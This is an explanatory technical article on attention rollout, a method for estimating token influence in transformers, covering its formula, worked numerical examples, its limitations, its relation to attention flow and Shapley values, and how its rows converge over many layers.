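# Attention rollout: how it estimates token influence in transformers, and how far it holds in encoders, decoders and diffusion models

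## How attention rollout works and what it was built for

Attention rollout is a method for estimating how much each part of a transformer's input influences each position of its output. A transformer computes tables of attention weights in each of its layers, and rollout multiplies these tables together, layer by layer, to relate the last layer directly to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed it as a diagnostic tool for language models, and other researchers later applied it to images. Rollout takes little compute because it needs only one run of the model and no gradients (the derivatives that many rival methods obtain by a backward pass through the network). Its faithfulness, meaning how well its scores match what the model's output depends on, differs a good deal between kinds of transformer.

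### Tokens, attention and the residual connection

The transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation. It processes tokens, which are words or fragments of words in text and small square patches in images. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first represents only that token. A stack of layers then updates the vectors one layer at a time.

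Attention is the step that moves content between positions. For each position, the model computes a weight for every position it may read from, then takes the weighted average of those positions' value vectors. A position's value vector is the content it passes on when another position attends to it, while the weight measures how strongly the other position attends. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats each position's weights as a probability vector over the tokens it reads from. Stacked as rows, these vectors form a square table with one row and one column per token. Row i holds the weights position i gives to each token, and column j holds the weights all positions give to token j.

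A layer normally has several attention heads, each of which computes its own table from its own learned parameters. Averaging these tables gives one attention matrix per layer, A, whose rows still sum to 1.

A residual connection adds the output of the attention step to the vector already at the position, so the new content does not replace the old. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as reading from the vectors at other positions and writing its result into the vector at the current one. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, expresses it as the input representation plus everything added by the components of earlier layers. A layer also contains a feed-forward network with its own residual connection. This network processes each position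 separately, so it moves nothing between positions.

### Encoders, decoders and masked diffusion models

Transformers differ in which positions may read which, and for rollout that difference matters more than almost anything else about the architecture.

In a bidirectional encoder, every position can attend to every other, before or after it. The standard example is BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. Vision transformers, which classify images, have the same structure. These models often add an extra token, CLS, at the start of the input that doesn't represent any word or image patch. A classifier takes the CLS vector from the last layer as its input, so any information it uses about the sentence or image has to reach that position.

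GPT-type models are causal decoders. They are autoregressive, meaning that they write text from left to right and each new token depends on the ones already written. Each position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions, because otherwise the model could see the token it is supposed to predict during training. The causal mask enforces this by setting all attention weights on later positions to zero, so the attention matrix has only zeros above its diagonal. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the mask "a structural constraint, not a learned preference".

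A masked diffusion language model begins with a response made up entirely of [MASK] tokens. It predicts the tokens at the masked positions, keeps some of the predictions, and runs again on the partly filled text until no masks remain. Each full pass is called a denoising step, a term that in image generation means removing a little random noise from a picture. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* that, unlike in autoregressive models, each token can attend to all positions at every denoising step. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe standard masked diffusion models such as LLaDA as "effectively encoder-only, like BERT". These models are also trained much like BERT. The main difference is that the share of masked tokens varies at random from almost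 none to all of them, which allows the finished model to start from a fully masked response.

### Why raw attention stops pointing at the input

In the first layer of any of these models, the vector at position j still represents token j, so a large attention weight from position i to position j means that i draws heavily on that token. In the second layer, the vector at j is a blend of information from all the positions j attended to in the first layer. A large weight on it might therefore mean that the model is using token j, or that it is using information from other tokens that is now mixed into the vector.

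Gino Brunner and colleagues had measured the blending in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). After the first layer, they could attribute a median of 30.6 percent of a position's vector to its original token. That token remained the largest single contributor at every position through the first three layers, but other tokens began to overtake it in higher layers. Because a position gradually comes to represent its original token less, the word labels on a heat map of upper-layer attention are only partly right.

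Abnar and Zuidema studied the consequence in a model small enough to inspect. They trained a transformer with six layers, eight heads and vectors of 128 numbers on English sentences cut off just before the verb. The model had to predict from the CLS vector whether the missing verb should be singular or plural, and it reached 96 percent accuracy. The task suits the purpose because grammar determines which word the answer should depend on. In "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", even though "cabinets" is plural.

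In the last layer, the CLS position spread its attention almost evenly over the sentence, which taken alone would suggest that all the words mattered about equally. But in *attention flow*, a plain-language account of the work, Abnar (2020) reports that in layer 1 the position of the missing verb attended mostly to "key", and in layer 3 CLS attended mostly to the position of the missing verb. If that reading is right, information about "key" reached the classifier in two hops. No single layer's table shows both hops, so one has to chain the tables together to recover the route.

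Abnar and Zuidema wanted "a better diagnostic tool for visualization and debugging". They did not aim to change the model or improve its predictions, and they accepted from the outset that attention is not the same as explanation.

### The calculation

Rollout assumes that an attention weight of 0.3 from position i to position j means that 30 percent of what i takes in during that layer comes from j. Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers would combine these proportions across layers, but it would leave out the residual connection, through which each position also keeps its old content.

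Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's update in simplified form. If V is the table of vectors entering the layer, the output is V + AV, which equals (I + A)V. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere; it stands for every position keeping what it has. Each row of I + A sums to 2, because the rows of I and the rows of A each sum to 1. Dividing by 2 restores the reading as proportions and gives one matrix per layer:

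M = ½I + ½A

More generally, M = (1 − λ)I + λA, where λ is the attention share, the weight of the attention branch relative to the residual path. Standard rollout sets λ to one half, a value that follows from the rescaling and that Abnar and Zuidema did not measure in a model. As a result, after one layer, rollout always attributes at least half of a position's content to its own token, whereas Brunner and colleagues, using a gradient-based measure, found a median below a third.

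For a model with L layers, the rollout matrix is the product

R = M_L ⋯ M₂ M₁

with the first layer on the right, where it acts on the input. Entry (i, j) of R is the estimated influence of input token j on position i at the top of the model. A product of matrices whose rows sum to 1 has rows that sum to 1 too, so every row of R divides a total of 1 among the input tokens.

Each entry of R can also be read as a sum over paths. The model can be drawn as a grid with one column of nodes for the input and one for each layer. A path from an input token to an output position moves forward one layer at a time, and at each layer it either stays at the same position or jumps to another. Multiplying the entries of M along a path gives the fraction of the token's content that arrives by that path, and adding up these products over all paths gives the entry of R. Matrix multiplication computes this sum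 without listing the paths. In an encoder with n tokens and L layers, n^(L−1) paths connect each input token to each output position, so a ten-word sentence in the six-layer model of 2020 already has 100,000 paths per pair. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) uses this reading to class rollout as an "all-path aggregate", a score that adds up every path, however small its contribution.

R holds one number for every pair of token and position, which is usually too many to inspect. The part to use depends on the position where the model produces its answer.

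In a classifier, the row of R used is the CLS row. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains vision transformers to attend to images more as people do, takes this row over a 14 by 14 grid of image patches and stretches it to the size of the picture to make a heat map.

A causal decoder predicts the next token at the last position, so the last row of R is used instead of the CLS row. *DEX-AR* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses this form of rollout as a baseline. It computes a new R for each word of the answer, keeps the entries in the last row that belong to the image, and adds them up over the whole answer.

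A diffusion language model has no single answer position, since it may fill masks anywhere in the text. *d²Cache* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) therefore sums each column of R to estimate a token's total influence on all positions. These column scores sum to n, the number of tokens, so a token with a score above 1 has more than an equal share of influence.

None of these readouts depends on which answer the model gave. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the rollout map is the same whether one asks about "cat" or "dog". PyHealth, an open-source library for models of health records, therefore labels rollout "class-agnostic", and its rollout function accepts a target class as an argument but ignores it.

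Abnar and Zuidema also show how to look at one head at a time. Because each layer merges its heads' outputs before passing them on, they keep a single head's table only in the layer of interest and multiply it by the rollout of all the layers below, with the heads in those layers merged.

The number of multiplications depends on how much of R one needs. A single row takes about L·n² if one starts with that row of M_L and multiplies it by each lower layer's matrix in turn. Column scores take about the same number, starting from a row of ones. The full matrix takes about L·n³ by ordinary multiplication. For 28 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 28 million multiplications for a single row and 28 billion for the full matrix. Abnar and Zuidema give the complexity of rollout as depth times n², which holds for a single row but not for the full matrix. Implementations do not always use the shorter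 method. PyHealth's code multiplies the full matrices and then picks out the CLS row.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented model with two layers and three tokens, ordered "key", "cabinets" and CLS. The table shows the attention matrix of layer 1 before and after adding the residual connection.

| Layer 1, position | Row of A (key, cabinets, CLS) | Row of M = ½I + ½A |
|---|---|---|
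| key | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
| cabinets | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| CLS | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

In layer 2, only the CLS row matters for the classifier. Its attention weights are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so a raw attention map of the last layer would show heavy attention to "cabinets" and almost none to "key". With the residual connection, the row becomes (0.05, 0.4, 0.55).

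To get the rollout, weight each row of M from layer 1 by the corresponding entry of that last row and add. For "key" there are three routes to CLS:

- it stays at its own position in layer 1, and CLS picks it up from there in layer 2: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- it moves to the position of "cabinets" in layer 1, and CLS reads that position in layer 2: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
- it moves to CLS in layer 1 and stays there: 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055

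The sum is 0.22. The same arithmetic gives 0.4075 for "cabinets" and 0.3725 for CLS itself, and the row's three values sum to 1, as they should.

The weight of "key" rises from 0.1 in raw attention to 0.22 in rollout, and more than half of the 0.22 comes through the position of "cabinets". That position attended strongly to "key" in the first layer, so when CLS attended to it in the second, CLS also received some of "key". Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout to capture this indirect influence. "Cabinets" still has nearly twice the weight of "key". Of the 0.3725 that CLS assigns to itself, 0.33 comes from the path on which CLS content stays at its own position throughout, and this amount depends heavily on setting λ to one half.

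Calculating column scores requires every row of the product, but the table gives enough to calculate them after the first layer alone. They are 1.3 for "key", 0.95 for "cabinets" and 0.75 for CLS.

### Attention flow, the sister method

Abnar and Zuidema published a second method alongside rollout, attention flow, which uses the same matrices M but treats their entries as the capacities of pipes. An input token's score is its maximum flow, the most that could pass from it to the chosen position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single path therefore carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights along it. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so their separate flows cannot simply be added. In the two-layer example, no two paths from the same token share a pipe, so the flow from "key" to CLS is the sum 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.45, compared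 with 0.75 for "cabinets" and 0.70 for CLS. These scores do not sum to 1 because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of the network available. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) later supplied the formal definition that the 2020 paper had left implicit. Flow requires far more computation than rollout, with a stated running time that grows as the square of the depth times the fourth power of the number of tokens. The two methods can also disagree about which token matters most. Abnar gives the sentence "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", for which a 24-layer BERT predicted "her". Flow pointed to Mary, while rollout, like raw attention, pointed to John. Abnar explains that repeated multiplication exaggerates the differences between tokens, and with them any error in the approximation.

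### Encoders first, decoders with a warning

The model in the 2020 experiments was an encoder. Abnar and Zuidema built it from the components of GPT-2, a causal decoder, but left out the causal mask so that every position could attend to every other. Their further examples used BERT and a smaller relative of it, which are also bidirectional. In the small model, both rollout and flow agreed better than raw attention with a deletion test, which replaces each token in turn and measures how much the output changes. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023) reports that after the first applications to language, researchers extended both methods to vision transformers, which are also bidirectional.

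Abnar and Zuidema warned in their 2020 paper that attention in a decoder is biased towards the beginning of the text because later tokens are hidden, and that both rollout and flow will have the same bias. They wrote that anyone applying these methods to a decoder "should first normalize based on the receptive field of attention", which is the set of positions that a given position can attend to.

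A small example shows why rollout favors earlier tokens in a decoder. In a decoder with three positions and two layers, where each position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions, the attention rows are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Rollout at λ = ½ gives the last position the row (0.32, 0.24, 0.44). The first token gets about a third more weight than the second, although the last position attends to both equally in both layers. The extra weight comes through position 2, which attends to position 1 in the first layer, while the causal mask prevents position 1 from attending to position 2. In an encoder with even attention, the two tokens would get equal weight.

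The paper gives no formula for the correction. Two years later, Metzger and colleagues worked one out for attention flow, designed so that equal attention weights would give every token the same score regardless of position. They state that the 2020 method was for encoders and that decoders needed a network of a different shape. They describe the uncorrected bias as favouring later tokens, but Jin and colleagues prove the reverse when all weights are equal. In that case, the maximum flow from a token to the answer position grows in proportion to the distance between them, so the earliest tokens score highest, as Abnar and Zuidema had expected.

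Plenty of later work applied rollout to decoders anyway. The formula in *DEX-AR* adds the identity matrix, normalises the rows and multiplies, with no step for the receptive field. Such uses probably explain why Jiang and colleagues' *d²Cache*, which presents a technique for speeding up diffusion language models, gets rollout's history backwards. It introduces rollout as "a widely used attention analysis technique in ARMs" (autoregressive models) and reports that it "can effectively generalize" to diffusion models. Its evidence is plots from one diffusion model and the performance of its own technique. It is fair to say that rollout is widely used on autoregressive models, but the method began with bidirectional transformers, and its inventors flagged the autoregressive case as the one needing repair. A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA, in which every position can read every other, is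 closer to the original setting than any GPT is.

That similarity is mostly limited to the attention mask. Rollout covers one pass through a model, but a diffusion model makes many, each with a different mixture of words and [MASK] tokens. Each denoising step therefore has its own R, and the 2020 paper gives no rule for combining them. Some diffusion language models also no longer resemble BERT. Kuleshov and colleagues describe a mainstream design, block diffusion, that generates blocks of text from left to right and uses denoising only within each block. Google's Gemma Diffusion works on 256 tokens at a time. In this design, later blocks can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, which restores some of the decoder's asymmetry.

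## What the formula leaves out of a transformer layer

Rollout would be exactly right for a network that had only attention and residual connections, provided that attention passed each vector on unchanged. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, similarly describe it as a simplification of the model that keeps the attention process, replaces the residual connections with identity matrices and ignores the rest. Everything that must be deleted from a real layer's computation to arrive at M = ½I + ½A is a possible source of error, but the size of the error in a trained model has to be measured.

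### From the real layer to M

Let xᵢ be the vector at position i when it enters a layer. In GPT-2 and models like it, the layer computes

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αₕ(i, j) · N(xⱼ) Wₕ

xᵢ″ = xᵢ′ + F(N(xᵢ′))

Here αₕ(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j in head h. N is layer normalisation, which gives a vector's entries a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Wₕ combines head h's learned value projection, which produces the value vector, with its learned output projection, which converts that vector into one the layer can add to the residual stream. Both formulas omit some constant terms that are the same at every position. BERT has the same parts but normalises after each addition.

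Rollout leaves out F and N, which reduces the layer to X + Σₕ AₕXWₕ, where X is the table of all the vectors and Aₕ is the attention matrix of head h. If every Wₕ is the identity matrix divided by the number of heads, the sum becomes AX, where A is the average of the heads' matrices, and the output is (I + A)X. Dividing by 2 gives MX and doesn't change any comparison between tokens.

The one half in the formula is therefore an assumption about the projections. If they scaled every vector by a factor c, the layer would compute X + cAX, and the attention share would be λ = c/(1 + c). This equals one half only when c is 1. If the projections shrank vectors to a quarter of their length, c would be 0.25 and λ would be 0.2.

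| In the layer | In rollout |
|---|---|
| Residual path and attention branch, in any proportion | One half each |
| Value vectors of different lengths and directions | Attention weights alone |
| Several heads, each with its own projections | One average matrix |
| Normalisation and feed-forward network | Nothing |
| Attention weights that depend on the tokens | Fixed numbers |
| Evidence for and against each possible answer | One positive number per token |

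Researchers who use rollout can accept these omissions. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) study how attention matrices combine over layers, and the missing parts don't matter for that purpose. They add that rollout scores should not be read as causal effects or as faithful attributions of the complete model, because those parts are missing.

### The weight of the residual path

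The three-token example shows how much can depend on λ. With the same attention matrices as before, the CLS row of R is as follows:

| λ | key | cabinets | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual path) | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.071 | 0.233 | 0.696 |

"Key" has more than twice as much weight as "cabinets" in the top row and less than a third as much in the bottom row. Their weights are equal at a λ of about 0.76.

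This is because a route with one hop between positions has one factor of λ, while a route with two hops has λ². When λ is small, the two-hop routes, which carry indirect influence, contribute almost nothing, and rollout does little more than add up CLS's attention to each token across the layers. That sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for "key" and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for "cabinets".

There is no strong reason to expect one value of λ to suit every layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compare a stack of residual layers to a numerical method that solves a differential equation in steps whose size may vary, and they let λ differ between layers and inputs. The order of operations in GPT-2 also suggests that λ may vary between layers. Attention takes a normalised copy of each vector as input, but the residual path carries the vector at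 its full accumulated length. If that length grows faster with depth than the attention output does, the attention share falls. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, even one λ per layer is not enough. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, points out that this model multiplies each branch by a separate learned factor for every entry of the vector, so the balance differs from entry to entry.

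In a causal decoder, the direction of the error is predictable. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that lowering λ in every layer shifts the last position's influence towards recent tokens, as long as later positions attend to later parts of the text than earlier positions do. In the previous section's small decoder with even attention, cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the last token's weight on itself from 0.44 to 0.75. For BERT, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) found that other tokens contribute much less on average than the roughly one half that rollout implies.

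### Value vectors that are short, or that cancel

Attention computes a weighted sum of vectors, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore multiplies each attention weight by the length, or norm, of the token's vector after the value and output projections. A token with attention 0.9 and norm 0.1 then contributes 0.09, while one with attention 0.1 and norm 5 contributes 0.5. Rollout ignores the norm, so it gives the first token nine times the weight of the second in that layer, although the second contributes more than five times as much. The same paper found that in BERT, the SEP token, which marks the end of a text segment, receives high attention but has a short vector.

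The norm measure accounts for the length of each vector but not its direction. If two tokens each have attention 0.5 and their projected vectors are equal and opposite, their contributions cancel, yet both rollout and the norm measure give each token a substantial share. The attention output can also point against the vector on the residual path and cancel part of it. Rollout then overstates how much of its own content the position has kept.

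*On Identifiability in Transformers* shows more generally that different attention weights can produce the same head output because their differences cancel. A head's output is AₕT, where row j of T is token j's projected value vector. In BERT, a head's value vectors have 64 entries, so at most 64 rows of T can be linearly independent. In a text of 128 tokens, many rows are therefore combinations of others, and some shifts of attention between tokens cancel out. Even if the weights must stay positive and each row of Aₕ must still sum to 1, a row can change in at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions without altering the head's output. The model would make the same prediction with the altered weights, but rollout would generally give a different R. In the paper's terms, the weights are not identifiable, meaning that one can't recover them from the output.

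Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof covers only how a head uses its weights, not how it produces them. A head computes its weights from query and key vectors of limited size, so it cannot produce every alternative set of weights that the algebra allows. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the original proof implied, though still not guaranteed to be unique. Uniqueness seems to me the lesser concern for rollout, because the model computes one definite set of weights for each input.

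Part of the attention weights has no effect on the output, but rollout multiplies that part through the layers along with the rest.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the ineffective part and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, the high attention to SEP in the middle layers disappears after the subtraction. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, likewise found that effective attention is less associated with the separator token on a set of language-understanding tasks, and recommend it for studying transformers. Abnar and Zuidema had suggested building rollout from effective attention. But effective weights can be negative and their rows need not sum to 1, so the product no longer divides a position's content into proportions.

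Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, offer a variant whose rows do sum to 1 and argue that its entries can never be negative. A three-token example refutes the second claim. If the tokens have one-dimensional projected values of −1, 0 and 1 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the variant changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These give the same output, −0.97, but they are not proportions because one is negative.

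### Heads, normalisation and the feed-forward network

Averaging the heads' attention matrices is exact only if all heads apply the same projections. Suppose one head attends entirely to "key" and another entirely to "cabinets". The average gives each word a weight of one half, even if the second head's projections shrink its output to almost zero, so that nearly all of the combined output comes from "key".

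Over several layers, averaging also links heads that may be unrelated. A head can respond strongly to the output of one particular head below it and barely at all to the output of the others. Multiplying averaged matrices gives the same weight to every sequence of heads, one from each layer. Abnar and Zuidema's model, with six layers of eight heads, has 8⁶ = 262,144 such sequences. They averaged the heads "for simplicity", but Rola stresses that a layer with several heads is not a single chain of proportions. A property of the average matrix can fail for the individual heads.

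The formula leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward network, which work on each position separately. They can still change how much each token contributes to the vector at a position, because that vector already mixes information from different tokens by the time it reaches them.

The 2021 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues gives the exact arithmetic for normalisation. Once the spread of the whole vector is known, normalisation acts on each token's contribution separately. It subtracts the contribution's own mean, divides by the common spread and multiplies each entry by its learned factor. This removes any contribution with the same number in every entry and enlarges one concentrated in entries with large learned factors. The output of BERT's whole attention block can then be written exactly as a sum of one vector per input token plus a constant. The sum shows what each token added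 in one run of the model, but it does not predict what would happen without the token, because both the spread and the attention weights would change.

The feed-forward network's output is harder to divide among tokens, because applying a nonlinear function to a sum differs from applying it to each part and adding the results. If "key" has contributed (3, 0) to a position's vector and "cabinets" (0, 1), and the feed-forward network adds (−3, 4), the result is (0, 5). Everything left is in the entry that came from "cabinets", but rollout's proportions do not change. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) handle the nonlinearity with integrated gradients, which divides a function's output among its inputs so that the parts add up to the whole. They found that feed-forward networks alter the mixture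 of token contributions in both BERT and GPT-2, although the surrounding residual connections and normalisation undo some of the effect.

### Fixed weights, and no sign or target

Rollout treats the attention weights as fixed, but in the model they depend on the tokens. Position i's query vector and position j's key vector determine how strongly i attends to j, and the weights in each row sum to 1, so increasing one reduces the total left for the others. A token can therefore influence a position by changing which other tokens it attends to.

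Suppose a model reads "2: red, green, blue" and must answer with the color at the given place in the list. It uses the "2" to direct its attention to "green" and then copies that word. Changing the "2" to a "3" changes the answer to "blue". Rollout may give the "2" some weight for the content it passes to the answer position, but none for selecting "green". The rollout maps for the two inputs will show the attention moving from "green" to "blue", but neither map alone shows that the number caused the move.

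Every entry of R is also zero or positive, so in a review that calls a film "not good", the weight of "not" doesn't show whether the word pushes the classifier towards a negative verdict or away from it. A common fix is Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), by Chefer and colleagues, which Cui and Fan examine in detail. Before the multiplication, GAE weights each attention entry by its gradient, which is how much the score of a chosen answer would rise if the entry increased slightly. The map then depends on the answer, so "cat" and "dog" can get different maps for the same picture. But GAE keeps only the positive gradients, so it still can't show evidence against an answer.

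It also brings back the problem of λ in another form. In the version Cui and Fan give, the balance between the residual path and attention depends on the scale of the output. Each layer's matrix is the identity plus the gradient-weighted attention, and its rows are not normalized to sum to 1. Doubling the answer's score, for instance by a change of units, doubles the gradient term but leaves the identity unchanged.

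### Attention flow and the Shapley value

One theoretical result appears to favor attention flow, a related method, over rollout. It concerns the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A player's Shapley value is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. The rule's attractive properties include giving zero to a player who never changes the payoff and equal shares to two players who always add the same amount.

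In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) treat the tokens of one layer as players in a cooperative game. A group's payoff is the total flow through the attention network when only the tokens in that group can carry flow. They argue that blocking one token does not change the flow through the others, so each token always adds exactly its own flow to the payoff, and that flow is therefore its Shapley value.

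"Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" proves that raw attention weights are not Shapley values, and extends the proof to rollout in one sentence, as a trivial case. Shapley values must add up to the total payoff, so if attention weights were Shapley values, the payoff would be the sum of the weights. Each token that attends to others hands out weights that sum to 1, so each adds the same amount to the payoff and should get the same score. But tokens do not receive equal attention, which is a contradiction. The argument also applies to rollout because the rows of its matrix R sum to 1.

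Neither half of the result holds up well. Metzger and colleagues note that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in later layers. If two tokens can each send 0.5 into a position whose only outgoing pipe has capacity 0.5, whichever joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each token's Shapley value is 0.25, the average over both orders, but a maximum-flow algorithm may route everything through one of them. Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by computing each token's flow separately and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. This makes flow a Shapley value by construction, and they call the correspondence trivial.

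The same construction works for any list of numbers. If a group's payoff is the sum of its members' rollout scores, then those scores are also Shapley values. The claim that no game exists for rollout is therefore false if read literally. The proof rules out only games in which the remaining tokens take over an absent token's attention.

Even a correct proof would guarantee little about the model, because the payoff is the amount of flow in a network built from attention weights. Reversing the final classifier, so that every "yes" becomes a "no", would not change the flows or their Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct. The construction also does not support their claim that total flow reflects the model's confidence, because the flow network contains no information about the output.

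The guarantee of zero for irrelevant tokens never applies in an encoder. Softmax, the function that produces attention weights, gives every allowed position a weight above zero, so every token has some flow. Even a token that the prediction does not depend on can have a large flow.

A Shapley value for the prediction would need a payoff taken from the model's output, and computing it exactly would mean running the model on every subset of tokens. For 20 tokens that is more than a million runs, and estimates from a sample of token orderings can be imprecise. Deleting one token at a time takes far fewer runs, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that the resulting scores are Shapley values only in special cases. If either of two words in a sentence would be enough for the prediction, deleting just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

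## What happens to rollout as layers are multiplied

The omissions described so far arise within a single layer, but multiplying layers together has a separate effect. The product of many matrices whose rows sum to 1 tends to have similar rows. In rollout, each row belongs to one output position, so R gradually stops distinguishing between output positions as more layers are multiplied. In a causal decoder, the rows can become identical only if all their weight is on the first token.

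### Why the rows become alike

Adding a layer to a rollout multiplies the current product on the left by that layer's M. Row i of the new product is a weighted average of all the rows of the old one, with the weights taken from row i of M. Each new entry is therefore a weighted average of the old entries in its column, so the largest entry in a column can't rise and the smallest can't fall. The gap between them shrinks or stays the same with each layer.

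*Convergence of products of stochastic matrices with positive diagonals* (2007) uses the same arithmetic to model opinions. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, including their own. The paper calls a matrix with equal rows a consensus matrix, because applying it leaves everyone with the same opinion. The residual path corresponds to the weight each person gives their own previous opinion, which slows agreement but usually doesn't prevent it.

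It also matters that rollout multiplies each new matrix on the left. *On Backward Product of Stochastic Matrices* (2011) recounts a theorem by Chatterjee and Seneta that if the rows of such a product become alike, they also settle on fixed values, because averaging identical rows gives the same row again. Once the lower layers have made the rows of R equal, R stays the same whether the layers above attend to a single token or to all of them evenly.

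### The Dobrushin coefficient

Biccari and colleagues measure how alike the rows are with the Dobrushin coefficient, κ. To compare two rows, take the smaller of their two entries for each token and add these up. The sum is the rows' overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they give weight to entirely different tokens. The coefficient is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two rows:

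κ(R) = 1 − min over i, k of Σⱼ min(Rᵢⱼ, Rₖⱼ)

The rows (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) overlap by 0.7, so if they are the two least similar rows, κ is 0.3. Rola defines κ as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two least similar rows, which gives the same number.

Let v be the average of all the rows of R. Its entry for token j is the token's column score divided by n, the number of tokens. Biccari and colleagues show that every row i satisfies

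Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ 2 · (n − 1)/n · κ(R)

This follows because the difference between a row and the average row v is the average of that row's differences from all n rows. One of those is its difference from itself, which is zero, and each of the others is at most 2κ(R). If κ(R) is 0.001, no row differs from v by more than 0.002 in total. Conversely, at least one row must differ from v by κ(R) or more.

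The coefficient of a matrix product is at most the product of the matrices' coefficients, so κ(R) is at most the product of κ(M) over all layers. For standard rollout, κ(M) is at most ½(1 + κ(A)). If every attention matrix has a coefficient of 0.6, each layer contributes a factor of at most 0.8, and κ(R) is at most 0.07 after 12 layers.

How quickly the rows actually merge depends on the attention pattern. Suppose a text has two passages of equal length, and every position spreads 99 percent of its attention evenly over its own passage and 1 percent over the other. The rows within each passage soon become alike, but between the passages κ(R) is still 0.89 after 12 layers. Now suppose eight tokens form a circle, and every position attends only to the token one place ahead in layer 1, two places ahead in layer 2 and four places ahead in layer 3. Each layer on its own has a coefficient of 1,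 the maximum. But the eight combinations of staying and jumping reach each token exactly once, so after three layers every entry of R is 1/8 and κ(R) is zero. The layer-by-layer limit can therefore greatly understate how quickly the rows merge.

*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) cites the classical result that the rows of a product of independent matrices approach equality at an exponential rate as more matrices are multiplied. Attention matrices are not independent, because each layer computes its weights from the output of the layer below. In a network with only attention layers, the vectors at different positions become more alike, which makes the next layer's attention rows more alike and speeds up the convergence.

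Biccari and colleagues also measured κ in trained transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, each with its own token. κ was 0.17 in models with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, roughly halving with each added layer. They computed κ from R averaged over everyone in the test set. Averaging can itself make the rows more alike, so the rollouts for individual people may have contracted less.

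### What remains in a bidirectional model

A contracted rollout can still rank the tokens, but the ranking is the same for every output position. A small κ shows that the rows are nearly identical, whether they spread their weight evenly across the tokens or put it all on one.

A BERT-like model can fill both blanks in "The capital of France is [MASK] and the capital of Japan is [MASK]". Ideally, "France" would score highly for the first blank and "Japan" for the second. If κ(R) is close to zero, each word has nearly the same score for both blanks. The real network must have different vectors at the two positions, since it can predict "Paris" for one and "Tokyo" for the other, but in the simplified network that rollout describes, positions with equal rows would also have equal vectors.

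The loss matters less when only a single score per token is needed. Column scores, which Jiang and colleagues use to manage a cache, contain almost all the information left in R. A heat map from the CLS row is harder to justify, because any other position's row would give nearly the same map.

Some of the contraction may come from setting λ to one half. With even attention in an encoder, κ(R) equals (1 − λ)^L, which after 12 layers is 0.0002 for λ = 0.5 but 0.07 for λ = 0.2. If the real attention share is low, standard rollout greatly overstates how mixed the positions are.

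### Collapse onto the first token

In a causal decoder the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of every attention matrix, and therefore of R, is (1, 0, …, 0). If all rows of R become alike, they must all approach (1, 0, …, 0).

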